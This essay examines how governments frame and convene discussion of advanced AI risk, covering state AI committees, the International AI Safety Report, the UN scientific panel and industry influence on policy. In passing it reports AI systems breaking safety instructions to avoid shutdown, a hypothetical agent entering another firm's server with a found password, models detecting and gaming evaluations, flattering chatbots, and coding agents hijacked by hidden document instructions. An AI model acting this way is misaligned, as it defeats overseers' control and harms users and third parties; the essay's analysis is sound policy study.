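# How governments frame and convene public discussion of advanced AI risk

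## How governments take part in defining AI risk

Before a government regulates advanced artificial intelligence (AI), its officials have to decide what the danger is. They do much of this in public, by commissioning reports, appointing committees, inviting comments on draft rules and hosting international summits. The participants include frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models), academics and civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as charities, unions, campaign groups and think tanks). Participants divide their attention between two broad kinds of danger. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large-scale harm from misuse of AI or loss of human control over it. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, for instance through discrimination, fraud or surveillance.

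### Frames, convening, agenda-setting and capture

A frame is a way of stating a problem that selects its causes, its victims, the people competent to speak on it and the remedies that seem fitting. In communication research, Entman's *Framing* (1993) lists four things a frame can do: define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. For example, American news during the Cold War presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, and American support for the other side as the remedy. Entman also described an experiment in which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers said one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when they said 400 people would die under it. Entman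 cautioned that a frame can be present in a text without changing what readers think. This caution applies to research on AI policy, much of which analyses documents without measuring their effect on readers.

Governments convene when they use their standing to bring chosen people together to discuss an agenda the government sets. Agenda-setting is influence over which problems people discuss before anyone makes a decision. Entman's example was the debate before the 1991 war with Iraq. American elites argued about whether to fight at once or try sanctions first. Almost nobody prominent argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news and it gained few supporters. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for similar influence in six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. It draws on the political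 theorist Steven Lukes, who wrote about power that shapes what people take their own interests to be. Such influence is harder to document than a lobbying victory, because there may be no losing side to complain.

Regulatory capture means that public policy has moved away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, widens the definition to include other special interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law gradually comes to reflect the preferences of industry groups because they have more money than the scattered public and more at stake in any given law. It says AI is prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

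Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith, but a company does not capture a committee merely by giving evidence to it. To establish capture, one has to show that policy moved away from the public interest, which requires some view of what the public interest was.

### One event, four problems

Suppose a firm sells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. A customer asks it to tidy up some accounts. While doing this, the agent finds a stored password, logs in to another company's server and copies files from it. Nobody told it to do this. The logs are complete and everyone agrees on the facts.

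| Reading | What went wrong | Ministry or agency | Experts | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Someone's defences failed and an intruder got in | Interior or defence ministry, cyber agency | Security engineers, intelligence staff | Patches, incident reporting, tighter access to capable models |
| Safety | A system acted outside its instructions | Science or technology ministry, safety institute | Machine-learning researchers, model testers | Tests before release, limits on autonomy, a halt to deployment |
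| Consumer protection | A firm sold a defective product | Consumer or data-protection authority | Lawyers, consumer groups | Liability, refunds, fines, clearer warnings |
| Competitiveness | The incident, or a hasty reaction to it, could hurt the national industry | Economy or trade ministry | Company executives, economists | Common standards, public investment, light rules |

(A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks.)

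Each row leaves something out. Security law works best when there is a human intruder to find and prosecute, and in this case there may not be one. Consumer law more readily protects the customer who bought the agent than the company whose server the agent entered, because that company bought nothing. Under the safety reading, investigators need to know how the developer trained the model, but the developer holds most of that information. The competitiveness reading has little to do with who was harmed.

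Governments can and do combine these readings. But one ministry usually gets the file first, and it will call the experts it already knows.

### Reports, advisory bodies, consultations and summits

Governments have four main instruments for turning an interpretation of AI risk into an official text. They differ in who sets the mandate, who picks the participants and who controls the final wording.

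An official report is an assessment that a government, a parliament or an international body commissions or publishes. The commissioning body writes the terms of reference and usually names the chair or the lead authors. Civil servants may draft the text and ministers clear it, or outside experts may control what it says, as they do for the International AI Safety Report and on the United Nations' scientific panel. Even then, the terms of reference set much of the report's framing before drafting begins. Connecticut's legislators, for example, asked their working group for recommendations on the ethical and equitable use of AI by state government, which gave the group little reason to write about loss of human control.

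An advisory body is a group that officials appoint to advise them, with no power to make rules. A legislature or an executive creates it, decides what it will study and chooses its members or the offices that will supply them. The members generally write their own recommendations, which officials are free to ignore. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found AI committees in 31 American states, created by statute or executive order, and read the reports that 18 of them had published.

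Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees' choice of participants was often in tension with their own calls for inclusion. New Jersey's committee, for example, wrote that the state should prioritise underserved communities, but of the 35 outside participants who informed it, 19 came from industry, 11 from academia and three from civic groups. The researchers judged that industry, government and academics played the more central role in most states.

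The same study compared the committees' concerns with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that draws on 65 documents about AI risk. Of those documents, 48 per cent discuss AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, but none of the 18 committees did. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appear in 57 per cent of the documents and were raised by 16 per cent of the committees (13 per cent in another passage of the study). The committees more often raised the problem of AI systems that work worse for some groups of people than for others, which half of them mentioned, against 17 per cent of the documents. Some of the gap arises because the repository's compilers chose documents that set out to classify risks, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a state committee may have had only five pages to answer a question about chatbots in public offices. Still, the pattern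 is what one would expect from committees that mostly asked how their own state could use AI well.

In a public consultation, officials publish a draft or a list of questions and invite anyone to reply. Because participants select themselves, the process favours organisations that can pay someone to read a long draft by the deadline. The government writes the questions and decides which answers will change the text, so a consultation can reveal competing frames without any of them influencing the outcome. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study by Bakiner of 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act. Different groups framed their concerns differently, and respondents also disagreed with lawmakers about how the characteristics of AI should inform regulation and what form legal oversight should take.

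The government hosting a summit chooses the theme, the date and most of the guests. It has less control over the wording of the declaration, because the attending governments negotiate it and any of them can decline to sign. Company heads may attend, as Sam Altman of OpenAI did at Bletchley Park in 2023, but the declaration from that summit was an agreement between governments.

### Imagined futures

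The frame for a single problem often rests on a wider picture of where a technology is taking a country. Jasanoff and Kim (2009), in *Containing the Atom*, called such pictures sociotechnical imaginaries and used nuclear power as their example. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed containment. In South Korea, the dominant idea was "atoms for development". The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and Jasanoff and Kim traced the difference to what each had imagined nuclear power to be for.

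Jasanoff later broadened the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries from nations to companies, social movements and professional bodies. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025) quotes her 2015 definition of them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on a shared understanding of social life, and the people who hold them believe that science and technology can bring them about. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, by Jasanoff's colleagues at the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes imaginaries as less explicit, less tied to one issue and less politically accountable than problem frames and policy agendas. Because an imaginary is often not fully put into words, it is harder to question than a frame, which a minister can be asked to defend.

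Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, used the concept to compare the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They read fourteen documents from 2017 to 2021, including plans, speeches and a summit summary, and found that the four governments made much the same argument. The governments presented AI as inevitable, whether they called it a revolution or the latest in a proud line of inventions. They argued that their countries had to take part because other nations were racing for AI, and that leaders had to act because the outcome was uncertain. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this call for action fits badly with the claim that AI is inevitable, since leaders can do little to steer something nobody can stop.

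Governments described quite different futures for AI. German officials stressed manufacturing and ethics, and President Macron spoke of a humanist renaissance. The Trump administration promised to remove obstacles to American industry. Chinese planners wrote of AI that could sense changes in the public mood and help keep society stable. In much of this material, the danger is falling behind. The US Department of Defense, for example, warned that failure to adopt AI would erode alliances and lower the standard of living.

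Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that such documents can help to bring about what they describe. A government announces a vision, then funds research and sets up organisations to match it. Companies and voters come to expect results, and what began as one option becomes a requirement. This process, which they call lock-in, is plausible, but their evidence comes only from the documents, and they expect resistance and reversals. In *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng (2025) interviewed people from industry, government, academia, the media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany. Their comparison challenges the notion that a nation has one view of AI, so it is safer to read a strategy as the vision of the government that published it.

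### Three narratives about risk

Oldenburg and Papyshev study the people who argue about AI risk rather than national visions. They distinguish three narratives and compare the future predicted in each, the social order assumed, the role given to science and the room left for human choice.

Proponents of the existential-risk narrative believe that AI systems more capable than people would pursue their own goals and could disempower or kill humanity. They call for international coordination to halt or strictly limit development. Accelerationists believe that technology is the source of nearly everything good and that the threat comes from regulators and pessimists who slow it down. Critical scholars focus on surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias, and want the affected communities to share in decisions, including decisions not to build a system.

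An existential-risk advocate would probably see the intruding agent as an early case of a system getting out of control. An accelerationist might see a fault that engineers will fix if no one bans the product first. A critical scholar would want to know whose files were copied and who profits from selling the agent.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each of the three camps presents the future as more or less settled unless people adopt its remedy, which narrows the choices governments consider. They see traces of this thinking in policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a regulatory threshold at 10^26 computing operations, treating a model's size as a measure of its danger. The Trump administration's order on removing barriers to American leadership is closer to the accelerationists' view. Britain's safety institute covers both catastrophic risks and present harms such as bias,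 so a single official body can draw on more than one narrative.

The evidence for this is limited, because Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one text for each narrative: *The Problem* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with human extinction; *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute. Manifestos are sharper than the movements around them, so comparing three of them will exaggerate the distance between the camps. They are also very explicit, which on the Harvard account makes them look more like frames than imaginaries. The evidence for a link to policy is weaker still. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's text dates from 2025, two years after Biden's order, so it can only stand in for older ideas, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know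 how such ideas reach policymakers. The three narratives are useful for sorting arguments, but they do not show who persuaded whom.

### From the first strategies to 2026

China published its national AI plan in July 2017. France and Germany followed in 2018, when the White House also held a summit for American industry and Vermont set up a task force. Governments then wrote mainly about opportunity and competition. In 2023 their focus shifted to catastrophic risk. Biden signed his executive order, and in November Britain hosted the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park and launched its safety institute. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024. After the 2024 American election, the Trump administration began to dismantle Biden's policies, which it saw as obstacles to innovation. Congress rejected the administration's proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Further global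 AI summits took place in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. As of late 2026, the next is due in Geneva in 2027.

Observers interpret this record in four ways. Some think governments are most useful when they assemble scientific evidence, so that countries and parties can argue about policy from the same facts. Others think companies define the problem first, because they build the systems and know them best, and officials then adopt their terms. A third group thinks governments frame risk to serve their own goals, such as growth, security and prestige. Many critics also say official discussion leaves out the people AI already affects and the harms they report.

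## The view that governments should assemble shared scientific evidence

Supporters of shared scientific evidence expect countries to go on disagreeing about AI policy, because countries have different industries, rivals and ideas of what the state is for. But they think negotiators will get further if they are not also arguing about what the technology can do. For example, a government that wants to license the most capable AI models and one that wants to subsidise them both need to know whether such a model can help an untrained person make a pathogen.

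On this view, governments should commission the work because private authors cannot easily get other countries to accept their findings. Stanford University already publishes a yearly AI Index, and the research organisation Epoch AI tracks the capabilities of new models. But when a company describes the dangers of its own model, readers have reason to wonder what it left out, and one government's assessment looks like a negotiating position to its rivals. If thirty governments ask for a report, nominate people to comment on it and get the chance to correct errors, they will find it harder to dismiss the result. The argument assumes only that governments trust an account more when they helped commission it, not that they are better than anyone else at establishing facts.

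UN Secretary-General António Guterres says on the web page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand." The case for shared evidence is strongest for countries with few experts of their own. According to the report, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance, and most governments in rich countries lack the technical staff to keep up. Government experts also mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. A ministry with no staff to test models may have to choose between a company's account and a shared assessment.

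### The evidence dilemma

Convincing evidence that a technology does harm often arrives after the harm. The two main official reports on AI call this the evidence dilemma. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The United Nations panel puts more weight on the danger of waiting, since the evidence might come too late for the decisions that needed it.

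The speed of AI progress makes the problem worse. One study that the UN panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become roughly three to eight times longer between one annual report and the next. Usage figures also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. Five months later, the UN panel's figure for conversational AI was over a billion.

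Waiting may not produce better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Researchers learn more about most products the longer they study them, but each new AI model may be harder to test than the one before.

In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies acted without proof that the models would do so. In July 2026 the United Nations panel still listed the extent of this risk as poorly understood, so a government that had insisted on proof before acting would still not have acted.

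Employment illustrates the opposite danger. One study found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms. The UN panel presents this finding alongside Danish data, which show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. If Denmark had legislated on the American figures alone, it might have created an expensive programme for a problem it did not have.

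A shared assessment cannot settle which mistake is worse, because that depends on how bad and how reversible the harm would be and on the drawbacks of the precaution. But officials who know how limited the evidence is can at least prefer measures they can undo.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. The report's secretariat was based in Britain's safety institute, and the UK government (2025) agreed with the other countries to keep providing it until they found it a long-term international home. By 2026, Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded,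 was sharing the secretariat's work.

The chair holds most of the power over the text. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of rules for the first report, gives him the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. He also appoints a group of senior advisers. Governments nominate an expert advisory panel, which comments on drafts and should meet at least twice during the work on each report. Some nominees are officials, such as Canada's chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and others are professors. According to the membership notice for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, panel members are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries.

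More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. They came mostly from universities, research institutes and think tanks, and none listed a frontier developer as an affiliation. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to the government nominees, the senior advisers, 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies. (The civil society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, so the categories are not watertight.)

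Bengio and the writing team considered comments from company and civil society reviewers and decided which to use; the reviewers had no veto. The 2024 rules gave government nominees a little more influence. The chair and the secretariat had to seek consensus among them, and if they failed, the chair decided. Nominees then saw a nearly final version, and any who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules did not offer companies and campaign groups this option, or require the writers to publish comments or explain why they rejected them. Unless the writers choose to do so, outsiders cannot check whether a comment from a company such as OpenAI changed a paragraph.

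The rules also require neutrality on policy, and the 2026 edition makes no specific recommendations. Political priorities appear in the forewords, where the British minister, Kanishka Narayan, writes of trust, adoption and prosperity, and the Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. Supporters of shared evidence hope for roughly this result, in which two governments with different priorities attach their names to the same account of the risks.

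*International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, by Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, records that an interim version came out in May 2024 with 75 contributing experts. The first full report followed in January 2025. A short update on capabilities appeared in October 2025, and another on safeguards in November. The second full edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

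The 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 one, which also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. These are malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of control; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. The 2026 edition reports more evidence than a year earlier that attackers were using AI in real cyber operations. It also reports that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their own frontier models, though most such efforts remained voluntary.

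The American position on this report is hard to establish. The United States attended the Bletchley summit, and the 2024 rules provided for a nominee from every country there. But Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries that nominated someone in 2026, and the list includes China but not the United States, although American researchers wrote parts of the text and American companies reviewed it. The absence is weak evidence of a policy, since Australia's seat was also empty in July 2025 and Australia is on the 2026 list. Still, the United States has the largest number of leading AI models, and it had no official nominee reviewing the text.

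### The United Nations panel and the vote on its members

The UN panel has a more formal mandate. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No country asked for a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records supporters' different reasons for wanting the panel. Iraq's delegate, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, wanted them to participate fully in shaping AI governance. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

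The panel's members review existing research and do no testing themselves. They must produce one report a year, which the resolution describes as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add briefs on particular themes. They must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Unlike an earlier UN advisory group, which gave policy advice and closed in 2024, the panel is a standing body, but the Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether to continue the arrangement. Funding comes partly from voluntary donors, who for the first report included Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

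More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and Guterres submitted a list of 40 candidates to the Assembly. The list had 19 women and 21 men. China, Germany and the United States had two members each, and no other country had more than one.

In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of panel members. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the American representative called the panel and its related dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Inquirer,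 a Philippine newspaper, she also refused to "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection was not transparent. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had links to a state-owned bank.

The panel had not yet published any findings, so none of this was a dispute about facts. The disagreement still poses a problem for the argument that official evidence earns acceptance. According to the panel, about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States. A report that the US government regards as overreach can inform every other government, but it has the least official standing with the government that has the most influence over the companies it describes.

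### The preliminary report of July 2026

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio as co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They had about three months to write. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. UN staff helped with editing and drafting but answered to the panel on substance, and the UN had no power to approve the findings.

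The report, which the panel released on 1 July, covers seven domains:

- the science of AI and its likely direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The United Nations panel mainly warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. It found that developers lack reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The panel also cites experiments in which attackers got AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts by hiding instructions in documents the agents read. It describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old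 flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The ability to find such flaws can help defenders repair software, but also help criminals break into it.

The panel discusses current harms at length. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. Chatbots that flatter users and confirm whatever they believe have encouraged paranoia and suicidal thinking in vulnerable people, and the panel links this behaviour to documented deaths. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has rendered "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". The panel also warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could weaken democratic accountability.

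The evidence for these findings varies in strength. An AI system that resists shutdown in a laboratory may not do so elsewhere. Some of the claims about chatbots and suicide come from lawsuits, and much of the account of Mythos comes from its developer. The panel acknowledges that it cannot say with confidence whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how AI will change the labour market or how well existing governance measures work.

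The panel is less careful about its promise not to prescribe policy. Its members write that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that the most urgent shift in governance is from moderating content to regulating the design of systems. They also call a UN-based platform a promising place for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. All three suggestions may be sensible, but they are policy advice, and governments that already suspect the UN of overreach will have noticed that the last one favours the organisation that houses the panel.

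### Comparison with the climate panel

The UK government said the rules it announced in 2024 drew on best practice in bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But governments cannot approve the text of either AI report, as they do with the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. IPCC scientists write long reports and draft a short summary of each. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line and approve it by consensus, while the scientists check that each sentence still fits the chapters behind it.

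| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | Elected scientists on its bureau, from nominations by governments and other organisations | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who settles the wording | Governments and authors together, for the summary | The chair | The panel's members |
| Where dissent goes | Compromise wording, or a recorded objection on request | A footnote or appendix for government nominees, under the 2024 rules | A general disclaimer |
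| Pace | A full assessment every five to seven years | Roughly yearly, with updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs |

A government that has approved every line of a summary cannot easily call it biased later. But line-by-line approval slows the IPCC's work and sometimes removes content. In Berlin in 2014, governments cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from one summary, although the full chapters kept the material. Governments may also still resist endorsing a report after approving its summary. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on 1.5 degrees of warming, but two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

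The International AI Safety Report is much quicker, and one person, Bengio, is responsible for it. But governments only advise on it, so none has committed to the text, and a reader who distrusts Bengio has little reason to trust the result. The UN panel divides responsibility among 40 people from every region and gives governments no say in the wording. Its findings also lack governments' agreement.

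The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a middle course. Experts would draft the annual report, and a separate advisory council could then add dissenting footnotes, amend the wording by a two-thirds majority, and approve the report by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. No single country could block the text, but a large enough coalition could rewrite it. If the council had divided as the General Assembly did in February 2026, the United States would have lost the vote but could still have recorded its dissent in a footnote.

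Line-by-line approval does not seem worthwhile for AI at present. A five-year cycle ending in July 2026 would have begun before ChatGPT existed. The countries that build the most capable models would also have strong reasons to dispute sentences about those models. Both AI bodies can publish faster without this step, but they have to win governments' acceptance after publication, whereas the IPCC has at least some of it beforehand.

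### Scope, dissent and shared leaders

The framing of both reports depends partly on their scope. The UN panel may not study military AI. In June 2025, the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only when describing an earlier agreement. By July, the fourth draft limited the panel's own work to that domain, and the Assembly kept the limit. The panel can therefore examine a criminal who uses AI to find flaws in a power station's software, but not an army that does the same. It also treats chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate where the military is concerned.

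The International AI Safety Report has a different scope, which its chair, Yoshua Bengio, set after consultation. The 2025 edition treated bias, including in hiring software, as a separate topic, but the 2026 edition does not. Bengio says the narrower report complements the UN panel, which covers discrimination, privacy and the environment. This is a fair reply for subjects that another body covers, but it does not address military AI, which governments excluded from the UN panel's scope.

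The phrase "evidence dilemma" itself frames the issue. In Entman's terms, it defines a problem, the slowness of proof, and hints at a remedy, acting sooner. Someone who thinks the worst fears about AI are speculation would say there is no dilemma and governments should wait for the evidence. The version by Bengio and colleagues is fairer to that person than the other version, because it counts premature rules as a drawback.

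Critics also worry that consensus hides minority views. The United Nations panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and says no member need endorse every point. The panel is open about this, but a minister who reads the warning about loss of control cannot tell whether all 40 members accept it or only 25. IPCC authors attach graded terms such as "medium confidence" to their findings, while the UN panel relies more on words like "may" and "could".

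The reports show disagreement about the evidence, though they do not name who disagrees. The UN panel printed the conflicting American and Danish job figures and reported economic forecasts that differ by an order of magnitude. The contributors to the 2026 Safety Report also hold very different opinions. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, argue that AI is a normal technology that will change society gradually. Geoffrey Hinton, another senior adviser, fears that it could wipe out humanity. A report that involved all three is unlikely to promote only one faction's position, although, according to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of any of them.

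The UN panel could fairly easily make dissent visible by allowing its members a footnote, as the British rules of 2024 already did for government nominees. At the vote in February, Britain's representative asked the panel to agree on how it would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

The overlap between the two bodies is harder to fix. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Mila, which helps run the Safety Report's secretariat, says several members of its community also contributed to the UN report. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was on the Safety Report's first advisory panel, according to the technology site TechRound.

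Some overlap is natural in a small field, and it helps the bodies avoid duplicating work. The UN report also differs from Bengio's own Safety Report. Only one of its seven domains is mainly about security, and it has far more on children, languages and the information that voters receive, which is close to Ressa's field. But the UN panel cites the Safety Report for several important points, including the evidence dilemma and the claim that companies largely design the tests of their own models. A minister who finds one of these points in both documents should not count it as two independent findings.

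## The view that companies define the problem first

A scientific panel can only review research that exists, and frontier developers produce much of the research on advanced models and largely design the tests. Some observers conclude that by the time a government drafts a text, companies have already named the danger, chosen how to measure it and proposed a remedy. Officials who reject a company's conclusions may still use its terms.

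### Why officials depend on companies

An official who wants to regulate dangerous AI models has to decide which abilities are dangerous, how to test for them and what should happen when a model fails. Few ministries employ anyone who has trained such a model. The developer's staff know what data went into it, how it behaved in early tests and which faults they fixed before release. The developer may already have a document that answers all three questions. An official can borrow its structure in good faith, because nobody else has offered a better one.

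Companies also control how much outsiders learn. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed policy experts about industry influence in the United States. One noted that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, while other developers still released such information. A former congressional staffer said that debating technical points with companies was like arguing with the military about strategy, because the military knows the statistics better and can always produce more. A British expert worried that technical discussion turns a political question, in which many groups have a stake, into one for specialists.

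A company can narrow the problem by choosing what to measure. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main goal of AI ethics. A company can measure and improve this, for instance by showing more women when users ask for pictures of surgeons. An official cannot use that improvement to assess job losses or police surveillance. The same researcher said companies tend to reply that such uses of AI have nothing to do with them.

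Companies have the most to gain before a proposal exists. A policy executive at a European think tank thought this stage might be the most important, because it determines what the draft law looks like. Campaign groups that answer a consultation months later are commenting on categories someone else chose. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes a New York Times report that the administration has discussed a working group of technology executives and officials to examine possible oversight procedures. Such a group would involve executives before there was any procedure to lobby against.

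### From a company policy to official texts

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were. The levels were based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Anthropic committed to testing its models for particular abilities, such as giving real help with biological weapons, and to having stricter safeguards ready before a model passed a threshold.

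Within weeks, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, a British government paper described a similar scheme. The first of its safety processes for frontier developers was "responsible capability scaling", in which companies would set thresholds in advance, test against them and prepare safeguards for each. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks of this kind and to say which risks they would regard as intolerable. The 12 company plans that Bengio and colleagues counted in their 2026 report were much like the one Anthropic had issued in 2023.

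Adopting the format also meant adopting several of Anthropic's choices. Thresholds concern what a model might be able to do, so bias in a hiring system already on sale does not trigger one. The developer usually runs the tests or picks the testers, and it judges the results. Wei and colleagues' interviewees raised the same example, along with companies' 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House. An executive at an American think tank said that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

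The dates do not prove that Anthropic's policy led to the British paper. Anthropic credited the broader idea to ARC Evals, a non-profit group that tests models and is now called METR, so officials could have taken it from that group. Drug regulators have also for decades required tests before approval. But Anthropic published a working version before the government did, and the official texts that followed kept its main parts.

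### How widespread the influence is

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, and most of the others were with people at research organisations, think tanks and advocacy groups. Four were with experts at European or British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

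| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it | Example an interviewee gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture (influence over universities) | 10 | Funding laboratories and so steering what they study |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
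| Status | 7 | Treating engineers who build AI as the only real experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

These figures show what experts believed in early 2024, when no rules on general-purpose AI were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union. An expert who picks agenda-setting from a list has recognised a familiar idea, which is weaker evidence than raising it unprompted. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest required, and named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

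Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked in news reports for industry influence on AI regulation. A group of seven experts met weekly for over ten months to discuss articles on the subject, and the researchers combined notes from these meetings with earlier work on capture, including by the tobacco, oil and drug industries. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerated claims about technology, and grouped them into five categories. They then recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 articles.

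The researchers drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a collection they had shared in a private discussion forum. For the other 75, they searched Google News around four events: the Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris summits and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only those from Reuters, which they considered the most reliable outlet, and filtered the headlines by keyword. They then chose 181 relevant articles by hand and took the 75 from these. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 articles as published around the four events, but the researchers selected only the Reuters articles on that basis.

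The two sets gave very different results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the group's own collection and in 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. The revolving door, meaning movement of staff between government and industry, appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent. The group had collected articles because they concerned capture, so the Reuters figures are the better guide. Even so, the researchers found capture in all but 11 of the 75 Reuters articles.

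The Reuters sample has its own bias towards stories about legal disputes, because its headline filter used company names and words such as "antitrust" and "rule". Breaking or evading the law was one of the two most common categories. Ignoring copyright law may be a serious wrong, but it is not evidence that a company shaped a government's idea of AI risk.

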